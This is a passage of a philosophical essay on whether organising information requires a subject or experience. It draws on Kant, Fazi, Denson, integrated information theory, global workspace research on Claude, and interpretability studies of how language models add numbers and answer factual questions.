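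If the phenomenal view is correct, a language model without experiences has no original intentionality, no matter how it was trained, how well it predicts or how many cameras it has. The view leaves open whether any model has experiences. Denson mentions subjectivity and intentionality separately, but on this view a system can have original intentionality only if it also has subjectivity.

Processing that has no original content would still structure information, and human beings would do a good deal of it too. Before somebody sees a cup as a solid object, the visual system works out depth from small differences between the signals from the two eyes. People don't experience these steps, and on Mendelovici's view the steps have no original content, but the cup would look flatter without them.

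## Whether organising needs a subject that unifies

The brain compares signals from the two eyes without the person noticing, but the result is one person's view of a single cup. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant argued that a mind can combine many items into knowledge of something only if those items can all belong to one thinker. If this is true of all organising, a machine that organises text needs a subject.

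### Counting the strokes of a clock

Suppose someone hears a clock strike three. Her senses give her three separate strokes, and Kant called such a collection a manifold. No stroke by itself sounds like "the third", so she has to combine them, which Kant called synthesis. She takes in the strokes one after another, brings the earlier ones back to mind as each new one sounds, and recognises them together as three. If she forgot each stroke when the next one came, she would still hear all three but wouldn't learn that it was three o'clock.

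A listener counting strokes doesn't hear their combination along with the sounds. Kant then argues that combining the strokes presupposes a unity that the combining can't itself supply. If three people in three houses each hear a different one of three strokes, nobody can count all three. Kant made the same point about a verse. If several beings each have one of its words in mind, none of them thinks the whole verse.

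Kant concluded that the "I think" must be able to accompany all my representations, because a representation that I could never think of as mine would be nothing to me. The listener must be able to ascribe all the strokes to the same "I", though she doesn't have to tell herself "I hear this" at each one. Kant called this condition the unity of apperception, using an older word for awareness of one's own mental states.

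The "I" is a formal condition, not a person or a soul. Kant illustrated this with a row of elastic balls, each of which passes its whole motion on to the next. If substances could pass on their thoughts this way, along with the consciousness of having had them, the last in the row would remember them all as its own, although it had not been the same substance throughout. The "I" isn't a feeling either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant* treats apperception separately from phenomenal consciousness, or experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's View of the Mind and Consciousness of Self* describes him as a functionalist almost 200 years before Putnam, because he understood the mind as a set of abilities. A machine might therefore meet his condition.

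Kant's argument doesn't show that every machine that combines things needs an "I think". Kitcher's *Arguing for Apperception* describes the argument as working backwards from a particular type of cognition to what makes it possible. It starts from someone who knows that it is three o'clock. A mechanical counter whose toothed wheel moves on by one tooth at each stroke of the clock also ends up at 3, and the wheel's position preserves the effect of the earlier strokes without anyone recalling them. A Kantian can reply that the wheel doesn't count and merely stops where people read "3". But part of Kant's point applies even to the wheel, because things have to come together somewhere to be combined, whether or not there is an "I think". Three counters that each receive one stroke will show 1, 1 and 1, so the strokes have to reach the same wheel to produce 3.

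### A structure in place of a self

Fazi keeps Kant's demand for unity but holds that in computing the unity belongs to a structure, not a self. She describes the mind as a structure that structures and looks for such a structure in language models. She calls what they do "synoptic computing", from the Greek for seeing all together.

Fazi's denial that an AI system needs subjectivity is qualified, because she replaces Kant's subject with structuring and calls the result a subjectivity that algorithms achieve. Here she draws on structuralism, whose critics complained that it abolished the subject. The philosopher Paul Ricoeur called it a Kantianism without a transcendental subject. Fazi answers that structuralists kept a minimal subject, a position within a structure.

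Language models have this kind of unity. In the four-word model, *cat* has a distance from each of the other words. If two separate computers had each organised two of the words, with *cat* on one and *van* on the other, the distance between *cat* and *van* would be undefined. A large model places its whole vocabulary in one space, and attention combines information from earlier positions in a single vector.

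It is less clear what calling this a subject adds. A gravel bar is also a structure that structures, since its pebbles have distances from one another and it slows the water behind it, so more gravel settles there. Fazi could answer that a gravel bar doesn't encode anything, but then the relevant difference is encoding rather than unity. Kant's subject is also more than a system of relations, because it is the "I" to which a thinker can ascribe her thoughts, and distances between vectors don't provide that.

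### Synthesis without an ego

Denson keeps the idea of synthesis without the unity of the "I". He relies on Sartre's early essay *The Transcendence of the Ego*, which describes a man running after a tram. While he runs, the man is conscious of the tram he has to catch, and no "I" appears in his consciousness until he looks back and thinks, "I was running." Denson also mentions Husserl's account of hearing, in which the notes just past remain part of what a listener hears now, before any reflection. Similarly, someone absorbed in a book may realise only after the last stroke that the clock has struck three.

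These examples are good evidence that people combine things without thinking about themselves, but weaker evidence against Kant. He required only that the "I think" *can* accompany a representation, and the reader can say afterwards that she heard all three strokes. Sartre accepted Kant's formula at the start of his essay and denied only that an "I" is actually present in every conscious state.

Sartre held that experiences are unified by their object rather than by an "I". If someone adds two and two on a thousand occasions, the fact that two and two make four unites those acts. Denson similarly attributes the unity behind a language model's synthesis to the world that people, communities and technologies share. This would explain why texts by millions of strangers fit together well enough for one model to learn from them all.

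But Sartre removed the ego from consciousness while still treating synthesis as conscious. The running man is vividly aware of the tram, so his case is an example of synthesis without a self, but not of the synthesis without experience that Denson needs. Denson regards the human origin of his model as an advantage because it gives human and machine synthesis a common form. Fazi finds presencing too human a notion for computers, and she also rejects Denson's claim that Kant's model is centred on human beings. She accepts "without apology" that her account is committed to unity, and she doubts that anyone has the unmediated access to reality that presencing seems to promise. Denson and Fazi are closer on subjectivity than this dispute suggests, because both describe synthesis in a language model without attributing experience to it.

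### Which comes first

Denson and Fazi both discuss a circle in Kant's account, in which synthesis needs the unity of the "I think" but also produces it. Fazi accepts the circle and calls it "self-reflexive rather than self-reflective", meaning that a structure refers to itself without anyone reflecting. This describes the circle but doesn't explain how it could start.

Kant could answer that the listener must combine the first stroke and the third before she can notice that the same "I" heard both. Her awareness of being one and the same therefore comes after this synthesis, while the requirement that the strokes be combinable in one consciousness comes before it. Similarly, the rule that crossing words in a crossword must share a letter applies before the solver writes anything, and the finished grid, in which they do share letters, comes at the end.

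The same distinction removes the circularity for a language model. Engineers give all the tokens vectors with the same number of dimensions, so the tokens lie in one space even while the weights are random. Training then turns this empty unity into a coherent order. This explanation doesn't fit easily with Fazi's claim that computational processes produce themselves along with their worlds, because people provided the unity that training started from.

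### A program built on Kant's plan

Richard Evans tried to turn Kant's theory into working software. *Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) presents the Apperception Engine, a program that constructs a theory to explain a series of sensor readings. The theory has to meet four conditions of unity. In his doctoral thesis, Evans (2020) says these conditions were inspired by the first half of the *Critique*.

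Their main example has two sensors, a and b, each of which is on or off at each of ten steps. Some readings are missing. The first two rows of the table show the input, and the other three show what one of their theories implies.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, input | – | off | on | on | – | on | on | off | on | – |
| b, input | – | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | – | – |
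| a, theory | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on | on |
| b, theory | on | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on |
| c, theory | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | off |

The theory adds a third object, c, that no sensor detects. It arranges the three objects in a ring, with b to the right of a, c to the right of b, and a to the right of c. At each step, every object takes the state its left neighbour had at the previous step. The theory reproduces all the given readings and fills in the missing ones, including those at the beginning and the end.

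The ring also meets the four conditions. A chain of relations connects any two objects (spatial unity). Every property and relation falls under some constraint, such as that each object is either on or off but not both (conceptual unity). The facts at each step satisfy all the constraints (static unity), and general rules lead from each step to the next (temporal unity).

The program searches for such theories by trying increasingly complex vocabularies, with invented properties and objects, and looking for the smallest theory that explains the input and meets the conditions. A theory's size is the number of starting facts plus the number of statements in its rules. The theory for the ring has six starting facts and two rules of three statements each, so its size is 6 + 2 × 3 = 12.

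Evans and colleagues tested the program on simple cellular automata (rows of cells that change by fixed rules), rhythms and nursery tunes, letter and number sequences from intelligence tests, objects that pass out of sight, and tasks that combine several senses. Each input was shorter than 300 bits. The program did much better than the neural networks they compared it with, which predate today's large language models. It reached human level on the intelligence tests, although the researchers had supplied the order of the alphabet. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans 2020) reports that performance dropped noticeably when any one of the four conditions was switched off.

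That result is evidence that requiring unity helps a program find the right order in very little data, but not that organising always needs this requirement. A language model has far more data, and nobody makes it satisfy these four conditions.

The conditions are also weaker than the word "unity" suggests. In another theory of the same readings, each sensor repeats its own cycle of on, on, off. The two cycles start at different points, and neither sensor affects the other. To satisfy spatial unity, the theory adds a relation between the sensors that none of its rules uses. The theory scores 16 with this relation and 14 without it, where lower is better, and it implies the same readings either way. Two independent sensors can therefore count as united because of a relation that does nothing. The program prefers the ring because it scores lower.

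In another of their examples, a single sensor alternates between on and off. Unless the input specifies that on and off exclude each other, a theory can cover every reading with two starting facts and no rules by making the sensor both on and off at every step. This theory even meets the unity conditions if the program invents an opposite for "on" and a different opposite for "off". To prevent this, people specify in the task that on and off exclude each other. They also turn the raw readings into symbols before the program starts, which Lerchner would count as the work of an experiencing mapmaker.

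In *The Apperception Engine*, a chapter in Kim and Schönecker's collection *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Evans sets out conditions for an agent to achieve "unity of experience". Compston (2024), in a review of the collection, takes Evans to claim that an AI system with Kant's architecture could be a person like us in at least some essential respects. In another chapter, *The Challenge of (Self-)Consciousness*, Baiasu (2022) argues that regarding such programs as cognitive agents is unwarranted.

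Baiasu's caution seems right. The theory of the ring has terms for a, b and c but none for the program, so nothing in it marks the readings as belonging to one "I". A defender of Evans could reply that for Kant, uniting representations in one object and uniting them in one consciousness are two aspects of the same act. But each of the four conditions is a property of a list of formulas, and a clerk could check it by hand. Whether the program has experiences would make no difference to how it arrived at the ring.

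### A measure of how far a system is one thing

Some scientists think a different kind of unity, in a system's physical causes and effects, does bring experience with it. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, proposed in 2004, identifies consciousness with a quantity called Φ (phi), which measures how much a system does as a whole beyond what its separate parts do.

In a simplified calculation of Φ, two switches start on or off at random, and each copies the other at every step. Anyone who knows both present states can predict both next states, which amounts to 2 bits. Cutting the signal in either direction, by replacing it with random noise, makes the receiving switch unpredictable and loses 1 bit. In this version, Φ is the loss from the least damaging cut, which is 1 bit here.

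If the first switch takes its state from an outside source and the second copies the first, no signal runs from the second to the first. A cut in that direction therefore loses nothing, and Φ is 0. The same holds for any system whose signals all run in one direction, however many parts it has. A circuit for "exclusive or" has to combine two inputs, because when both are random, neither alone gives any clue to the output. If the circuit has no feedback, its Φ is still 0, so according to Tononi's theory it can combine its inputs without a subject.

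Within one pass through a language model, information also flows only from earlier layers to later ones. But Tononi applies the measure to the physical machine, not to the program, and chips contain feedback loops. In 2015 he and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argued that conventional computers would still experience next to nothing, even while simulating a human brain in detail. If they are right, a system can organise information in elaborate ways with almost no integrated information.

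Conversely, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a large grid of very simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, but Aaronson considered this a refutation of the theory. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience. A low Φ doesn't show that computers lack experience if these critics are right, and if Tononi is right, we can tell very little about whether a system is a subject from how much it organises.

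### A workspace in the brain

According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in the 1980s, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel, outside consciousness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which makes it available to all these processes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader whose brain adjusts her posture without her noticing, but who can describe and think through a plan to go shopping.

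The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed a version of the theory with the biologist Jean-Pierre Changeux. In a 1998 experiment, Dehaene, Naccache and other colleagues asked people to judge whether a number was larger or smaller than 5. Just before showing it, they flashed a different number too briefly for anyone to report. People answered faster when both numbers were on the same side of 5. One objection was that people had merely learned to link particular numerals with particular keys. Naccache and Dehaene later found the effect even for hidden numbers that participants had never had to judge. The participants were conscious, but their brains had apparently sorted the hidden numerals by size without conscious access to them.

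Neither theory is well established. In 2025 a research group that included supporters of each theory published results from tests on 256 people that challenged central predictions of both.

### What a language model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something like a workspace in Claude, a family of models made by their employer, Anthropic. They measured how a small change in a model's internal vector at one layer affects its final-layer vectors, and averaged this over positions and 1,000 prompts:

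J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, for positions t′ ≥ t,

where h_t is the internal vector at position t. Combined with the model's table of output tokens, J gives a direction for each token. Moving the internal vector in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later. At any moment only about 25 of these directions are strongly active. Gurnee and colleagues call what such small combinations can express the "J-space". It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal vectors.

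In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was strongly active just before the model answered. When they replaced its direction with that of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split the vectors for various concepts into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, and a part outside it. Swapping the part inside put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the part outside. The latter effect disappeared when the researchers kept the new concept from re-entering the J-space.

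The method selects directions by their effect on output, so their effect on what the model reports is unsurprising, but other findings are less predictable. When researchers told the model to silently work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in its middle layers, although neither word was in the text. Without such an instruction, the target topic almost never appeared in the J-space. It sometimes appeared when they told the model to ignore it, though less often than when they told the model to think about it. Similarly, people told not to think of a white bear think of one more often than people given no instruction.

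Processing outside the J-space matters most to the question of whether organising needs a subject. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a story set in the past. When they asked it for the next word, it chose one in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the J-space. When they asked when the events took place, "past" did appear. So the model can organise a text by tense without making the tense available for report. When the J-space was suppressed, the model could still write fluently and process its input, though it had trouble with more complex reasoning.

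This comes close to Kant's distinction between representations that an "I think" can accompany and those that would be "nothing to me". Much of the model's organising is of the second kind, yet it still shapes what the model writes. But a state can be available for report without being ascribable to an "I", just as a printer can report that it is low on ink without taking the low ink to be its own state. In another test, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, then added the direction for "lightning" to its internal vectors. When asked what it detected, the model usually named the concept. This resembles a person reporting her own thoughts, but the model has learned how such reports sound from human writing.

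Gurnee and colleagues claim that language models have something functionally similar to the brain's workspace, but take no position on experience. They note that a language model has no clearly separate processors competing for access, and that it broadcasts information within a single pass, not through recurrent loops. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from invited experts, including the two neuroscientists whose theory inspired the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they exchanged several rounds of questions with a member of the team, and that the report changed partly in response.

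If workspace theory is right and the likeness is close enough, some language models may be conscious of something. Even then, the theory doesn't imply that their organising depends on consciousness, because most of the processing takes place outside the workspace. The model's more demanding reasoning does seem to need the workspace's function, but Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether experience comes with that function.

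### Understanding without experience

*Understanding without Consciousness*, a 2026 preprint by Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, makes the more ambitious claim that a system can understand a text without experiencing anything. It was posted on PhilSci-Archive, which does not require peer review. The paper distinguishes structural meaning from phenomenal access to meaning, which is the experience of grasping it. It argues that language models work with structural meaning and genuinely understand language, while Searle's Chinese room, with its fixed rulebook, does not.

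Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi's main example is the mathematical idea of a group, which grew out of the work of Évariste Galois. Once defined, groups had many properties that nobody had yet thought of. They conclude that there can be more meaning than anyone has experienced. This is close to Popper's argument from the unread tables of logarithms, and it has the same limit. They say the unknown properties are real because a mathematician who looked would be certain to find them, so their account still depends on a possible mind. The example also concerns what there is to understand rather than what understands it.

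They support their claim about language models with mathematics borrowed from quantum theory, which they argue fits both human thinking and machine-written text. They take this fit as a sign that people and language models both operate at the level of meaning. But the models learned from human writing, so a system that had only picked up its patterns would probably show the same fit.

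## What a description without mental terms explains and what it leaves out

An engineer could in principle describe everything a computer does as a series of voltages, or as the numbers those voltages stand for. Such a description would predict every output without mentioning a subject, a purpose or anything outside the machine. It is less clear whether the description would also explain the outputs, and the answer differs between two networks whose workings researchers have traced.

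### Adding on a circle

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a clock, except that the count starts again at 113 instead of 12, so 100 + 50 makes 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary token, so nothing about the token for 37 showed that it comes after 36. The network quickly learned the training sums but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all the others right.

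Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network gets its answers. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency, and it stores the sine and cosine of that angle. To add two numbers, it adds their angles, using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

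Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the remaining angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

A single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. At frequency 14, the right answer to 100 + 50, 37, scores 1, and 45 scores 0.998. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, 37 would score 5, while 45 would score about 1.4 and 38 about −2.

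Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. The loss rose significantly when they removed any one of the five frequencies, and fell by 70 per cent when they kept all five and removed everything else, so the rest of the output had only been adding to the loss.

They also followed the mechanism through training. The circular mechanism formed gradually from about the 1,400th pass, alongside memorised answers. Results on unseen sums jumped around the 10,000th pass, when a training rule that penalises large weights removed the memorised answers. Someone who watched only those results might say that the network suddenly grasped addition at that point.

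This explanation requires mathematics but no reference to anything in the world. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes the network as representing numbers as rotations, but saying that the network turns tokens into angles supports the same predictions.

Even "addition" is only one correct description of what the network does. Token 0 could instead stand for 1, token 1 for 4, token 2 for 4 × 4 = 16, and so on through the powers of 4, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 227. The 113 tokens would then stand for 113 different numbers, and the same network would multiply them. The step that added 1 and 2 to get 3 would now multiply 4 by 16 to get 64. As with the gate that computes AND or OR, the physical process fits both descriptions, which share the pattern of which two tokens lead to which third.

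### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The other network is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have got from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

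A language model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because they typically respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model that approximately reproduces the original's internal activity using 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them, and grouped similar ones by hand. In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features combine with features that promote naming a capital, which leads to "Austin". Another path leads to "Austin" without passing through the Texas features.

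Since the diagram describes the replacement model, they tested it by changing the activity of the original.

| Change to the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model continues with something other than a capital |
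| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

For the last test, Lindsey and colleagues found the California features by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. Sacramento is the capital of California, so the intermediate step affects the answer. Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the new features didn't belong to an American state. The researchers had chosen their labels and groups before measuring any of these effects, so they are less likely to have fitted the labels to the results.

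### Numbers in place of names

Suppose we call the Dallas features F1, the Texas features F2, the "say a capital" features F3 and the California features F4, and number the words the model can produce. The finding is then that F1 raises F2, that F2 and F3 together raise word 1, and that replacing F2 with F4 leads to word 2. Every prediction in the table still follows from this description.

The numbers are less useful for predicting the result of a swap that nobody has tried. If F5 is active in texts about Georgia, a researcher who knows this will expect "Atlanta" before running the test, but one who knows only the number has to trace F5's connections to the possible outputs or run the test. With numbers alone, the generalisation that a state's features lead to that state's capital becomes a list of pairs.

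The more often people can reuse a name, the more it shortens a description. Suppose, as a simplification, that each model has one feature for each of the 50 states and uses it to answer several questions, such as what the state's capital and largest city are. A description that uses only numbers needs a separate entry for every combination of state, question and model. If it uses names, it needs a label for every feature in every model, plus one list of facts about the states that applies to all the models.

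| | Entries with numbers only | Entries with names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 1 question | 50 | 50 + 50 = 100 |
| 1 model, 4 questions | 200 | 50 + 200 = 250 |
| 10 models, 1 question | 500 | 500 + 50 = 550 |
| 10 models, 4 questions | 2,000 | 500 + 200 = 700 |

The names make the description longer when it covers one model and one question, but shorter when it covers several of each or when the reader already has an atlas and doesn't need the list of facts.

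A researcher could use the label "Texas" to mean only that a feature is active in texts containing the word "Texas", without referring to the place. The researcher could then predict the model's answer from the word that usually follows "the capital of Texas is" in the training data, which would normally match an atlas. But if California moved its capital to Fresno tomorrow, swapping the Texas feature for the California one would still produce "Sacramento". The description in terms of texts would predict this correctly, but the researcher would have to mention California itself to say that the answer was now wrong.

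None of these labels is a mental term. Lindsey and colleagues do use some mental terms, such as when they write that the model reasons "in its head". They explain that they mean processing inside the network rather than reasoning that the model writes out. This explanation can replace the phrase everywhere, so the phrase adds nothing to the finding.

### How far to trust the labels

Lindsey and colleagues call their labels very rough. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose to publish successes. The company Goodfire repeated the method on a different task, picking a number greater than a given one. In Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the best replacement model reached a token accuracy of only 59 per cent, which the company considers consistent with Anthropic's results. A label describes a feature of the replacement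 model, so it may not apply to the original model and needs to be tested there.

The Dallas study also copied the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. Its diagram could show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why attention moved it there. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presented a method for explaining attention patterns by the features that interact to produce them.

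Other researchers have examined labels directly in earlier models. In 2023 Jing Huang and colleagues checked GPT-4's explanations of single neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and intervening on the neurons had little or none of the expected effect. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues described features that seemed to detect a simple property, such as a word's first letter, but stayed inactive for some words with that property because more specific features activated instead.

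The Texas label has better support than these, since the swap had the effect expected if the label is correct. But the swap alone doesn't distinguish a feature for Texas from one that only promotes "Austin" whenever the prompt is a question about a capital. Repeating the swap with a question about the state's largest city would help. If swapping in the California features then produced "Los Angeles", the result would fit the Texas label but not the narrower description, which covers only capitals.

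### The function and the gloss

Frances Egan would leave names like "Texas" out of the theory of how a mechanism works. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she draws on theories of vision and movement, including one that explains how a person reaches for an object. According to this theory, the brain computes the hand's position, subtracts it from the target's, and converts the difference into changes in joint angles. A sailor who knows where his ship and a buried treasure lie in relation to his home port could use the same subtraction to set a course. For Egan, the mathematical function identifies the mechanism and explains what it does in any environment. She assigns everyday content, such as "the position of the cup", to an "intentional gloss" that connects the mathematics with the ability people wanted to understand.

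Egan supports this with an imaginary device called Visua, which computes depth from two retinal images. On Earth its states vary with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical device vary with shadows, which helps creatures there see what is around them. A textbook for both planets could describe the device as representing "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows, but readers on Earth would find this unhelpful. She concludes that the choice of content depends partly on what an audience wants explained.

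Error is also part of the gloss. When Visua responds to a shadow on Earth as it would to an edge, it carries out its usual calculation, and the response is a mistake only relative to the task of finding edges.

The addition network fits Egan's account well, because trigonometry explains how the network works without mentioning anything that people count. But the network can equally well multiply numbers modulo 227, which raises a difficulty for her claim that a mechanism has its mathematical content essentially. Egan concedes that mathematical content also has a pragmatic rationale, because scientists want to use functions they already understand. The pattern that both functions share seems to be essential to the network.

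Her account fits the Dallas case less well. No short formula produces Austin from Texas the way trigonometry produces 37 from 100 and 50, because the choice of a capital is a historical accident. A complete list of the model's weights would be a mathematical description and would let us predict the answer, but it wouldn't provide the understanding that Egan expects from a familiar function such as subtraction.

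She has a good reply. In her view, the theory itself also includes general facts about the environment, such as that sharp changes in brightness usually mark the edges of objects. For the Dallas case, the corresponding facts are that Austin is the capital of Texas and that what people write reflects this. An explanation of why the model answers correctly would then have to mention Texas, whether or not any of the model's states is about Texas.

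### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett distinguished three "stances" for predicting what something will do, such as how a chess computer will move when its queen is under attack. Someone taking the physical stance predicts the move from the voltages in the computer's circuits and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes the computer works as designed and predicts the move from its program. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the computer as a rational agent that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and so expects it to save its queen. The intentional stance requires the least knowledge of the machine, and the same prediction works for chess programs that share very little code.

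Each move away from a physical description risks wrong predictions. Someone who thinks of a mercury thermometer only as a device for showing the temperature will mispredict what one does at 500 °C. A stance can also be useless. Saying that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants to warm it doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from its design.

Dennett claimed that the patterns people see from the intentional stance are real. He imagined Martians who can use physics to predict every movement a stockbroker makes while ordering shares by telephone. They would still miss something if they didn't notice that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he proposed that a pattern exists in data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item, even if nobody has found that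 shorter description.

By this test, ten models that use one feature per state for four kinds of question contain a real pattern, since 700 entries can replace 2,000. Inventing a language with a one-letter name for the list of 2,000 entries wouldn't change this, because the language's dictionary would have to include the list, and the name wouldn't help with an eleventh model. Dennett's test therefore makes content depend less on an audience than Egan's gloss does. Neither treats content as an extra ingredient inside the machine.

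Lindsey and colleagues also report a case where a word from the intentional stance was useful. They asked Claude for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended with "habit". When they activated "green" instead, the model wrote a sensible line that ended with "green" and didn't rhyme. They had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Saying "the model plans its rhyme" summarises these results and lets us predict that if the planned ending changes, the words before it will lead up to the new one. The researchers found such features in about half the poems they examined, so the summary may not hold generally.

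The intentional stance can also work where there is nothing of this kind inside. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation and looks up the right one. Its users could predict its replies by treating it as intelligent, yet it would have no features for states or rhymes. A defender of Dennett can answer that nobody could build a table that large, but the example still shows why the swap is better evidence than the correct answer "Austin". Assuming that a chatbot knows some geography is enough to predict "Austin", but not to predict "Sacramento" when F4 replaces F2.

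### The case for restraint

In his 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against "wishful mnemonics". A programmer might name a program's main loop UNDERSTAND and then assume that the program understands. McDermott proposed calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether its author could still convince anyone that the program understands. The numbered version of the Dallas finding applies the same kind of test, and the finding still holds. Lindsey and colleagues also had more reason for their labels than McDermott's programmer did, because they chose them from the texts that activated the features and then checked them by intervention.

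Murray Shanahan repeated the warning in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He accepted that people can harmlessly say their phone thinks they are in the car park, since nobody takes it literally, but they may take such statements literally when talking about chatbots. He pointed out that knowing "Burundi" is a likely continuation of "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The Dallas experiment shows that the processing behind such a continuation can have intermediate steps that match facts about places. Shanahan could still answer that these steps only help to produce likely words, and that knowledge in the ordinary sense involves much more, such as the ability to check a claim against the world.

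Krämer objects to describing machines in human terms partly because of the effects. Patients mistook ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turned their last words into questions, for an empathetic psychiatrist. She also thinks that comparing machines with people encourages the fear that machines will replace them. In her view, people work well with technical devices because the two differ, so a chatbot can be useful without being like a person.

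Krämer also argues that people process symbols without interpreting them. A pupil with tables of elementary sums can do a long calculation correctly on paper without thinking about quantities or knowing why the method works. Mathematicians calculated with zero for centuries before anyone interpreted it in terms of an empty set. She therefore regards the practice as a productive technique that people used long before computers, not merely as a defect in machines. If she is right, descriptions without mental terms also suit some human work, although the pupil, unlike the addition network, can stop and ask what the numbers are for.

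Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022) make a more general argument, based on parsimony, in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* They argue that rule-following and statistical learning are enough to explain what AI systems do, so "by economy of hypothesis" they prefer an explanation that assumes neither understanding nor any form of subjectivity. They wrote about systems such as GPT-3, which are much weaker than current ones, but the argument doesn't depend on how good the outputs are, because a more capable system still computes each output step by step.

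The argument is convincing for experience. If a complete account of the processing predicts every output, adding experiences to it doesn't improve the predictions. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco accept that this doesn't rule experience out, and that subjective properties might emerge in a very complex system. The same reasoning would remove experience from a complete physical account of the brain, so the reason for keeping it there has to come from somewhere else, such as people's acquaintance with their own experiences.

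The argument from parsimony is weaker against labels like "Texas", because on Dennett's view such a label doesn't add a hidden entity to the machine, and for several models and questions it makes the description shorter. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco also say that people can follow the exact route from instruction to response. People can follow each multiplication in the machine, but that doesn't mean anyone understands the route. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers took a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of tens of words, and even then they saw only a fraction of the computation.

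### What restraint makes hard to say

Garrido-Merchán and Blanco use a well-known example to argue that an image classifier doesn't understand what a panda is. The classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda. After slight changes to the pixels, it labels the photograph a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence, although people still see a panda. But this evidence relies on a description that mentions pandas. If we describe only the numbers, some inputs changed slightly and some outputs changed a lot, and neither result counts as a mistake.

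Explaining an error often requires the same vocabulary. Anthropic reports that Claude has a default mechanism that makes it say it lacks the information to answer. When a question concerns someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress this default and Claude answers. It declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude claimed that Batkin plays chess. Without intervention, the model can make up an answer through a similar error if it has seen a name but learned nothing else about the person.

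If the features are only numbered, the same finding is that F6 suppresses F7 and a certain kind of sentence follows. This predicts what happens in both cases, but it does not distinguish Jordan, where suppressing the default leads to a true answer, from Batkin, where it leads to a false one. To say that the features misfired, one has to say what they should respond to, and that involves whether the model has learned anything about the person. Egan can call this a gloss relative to the task of answering truthfully, but it is still the part of the explanation that an engineer needs to reduce false answers.

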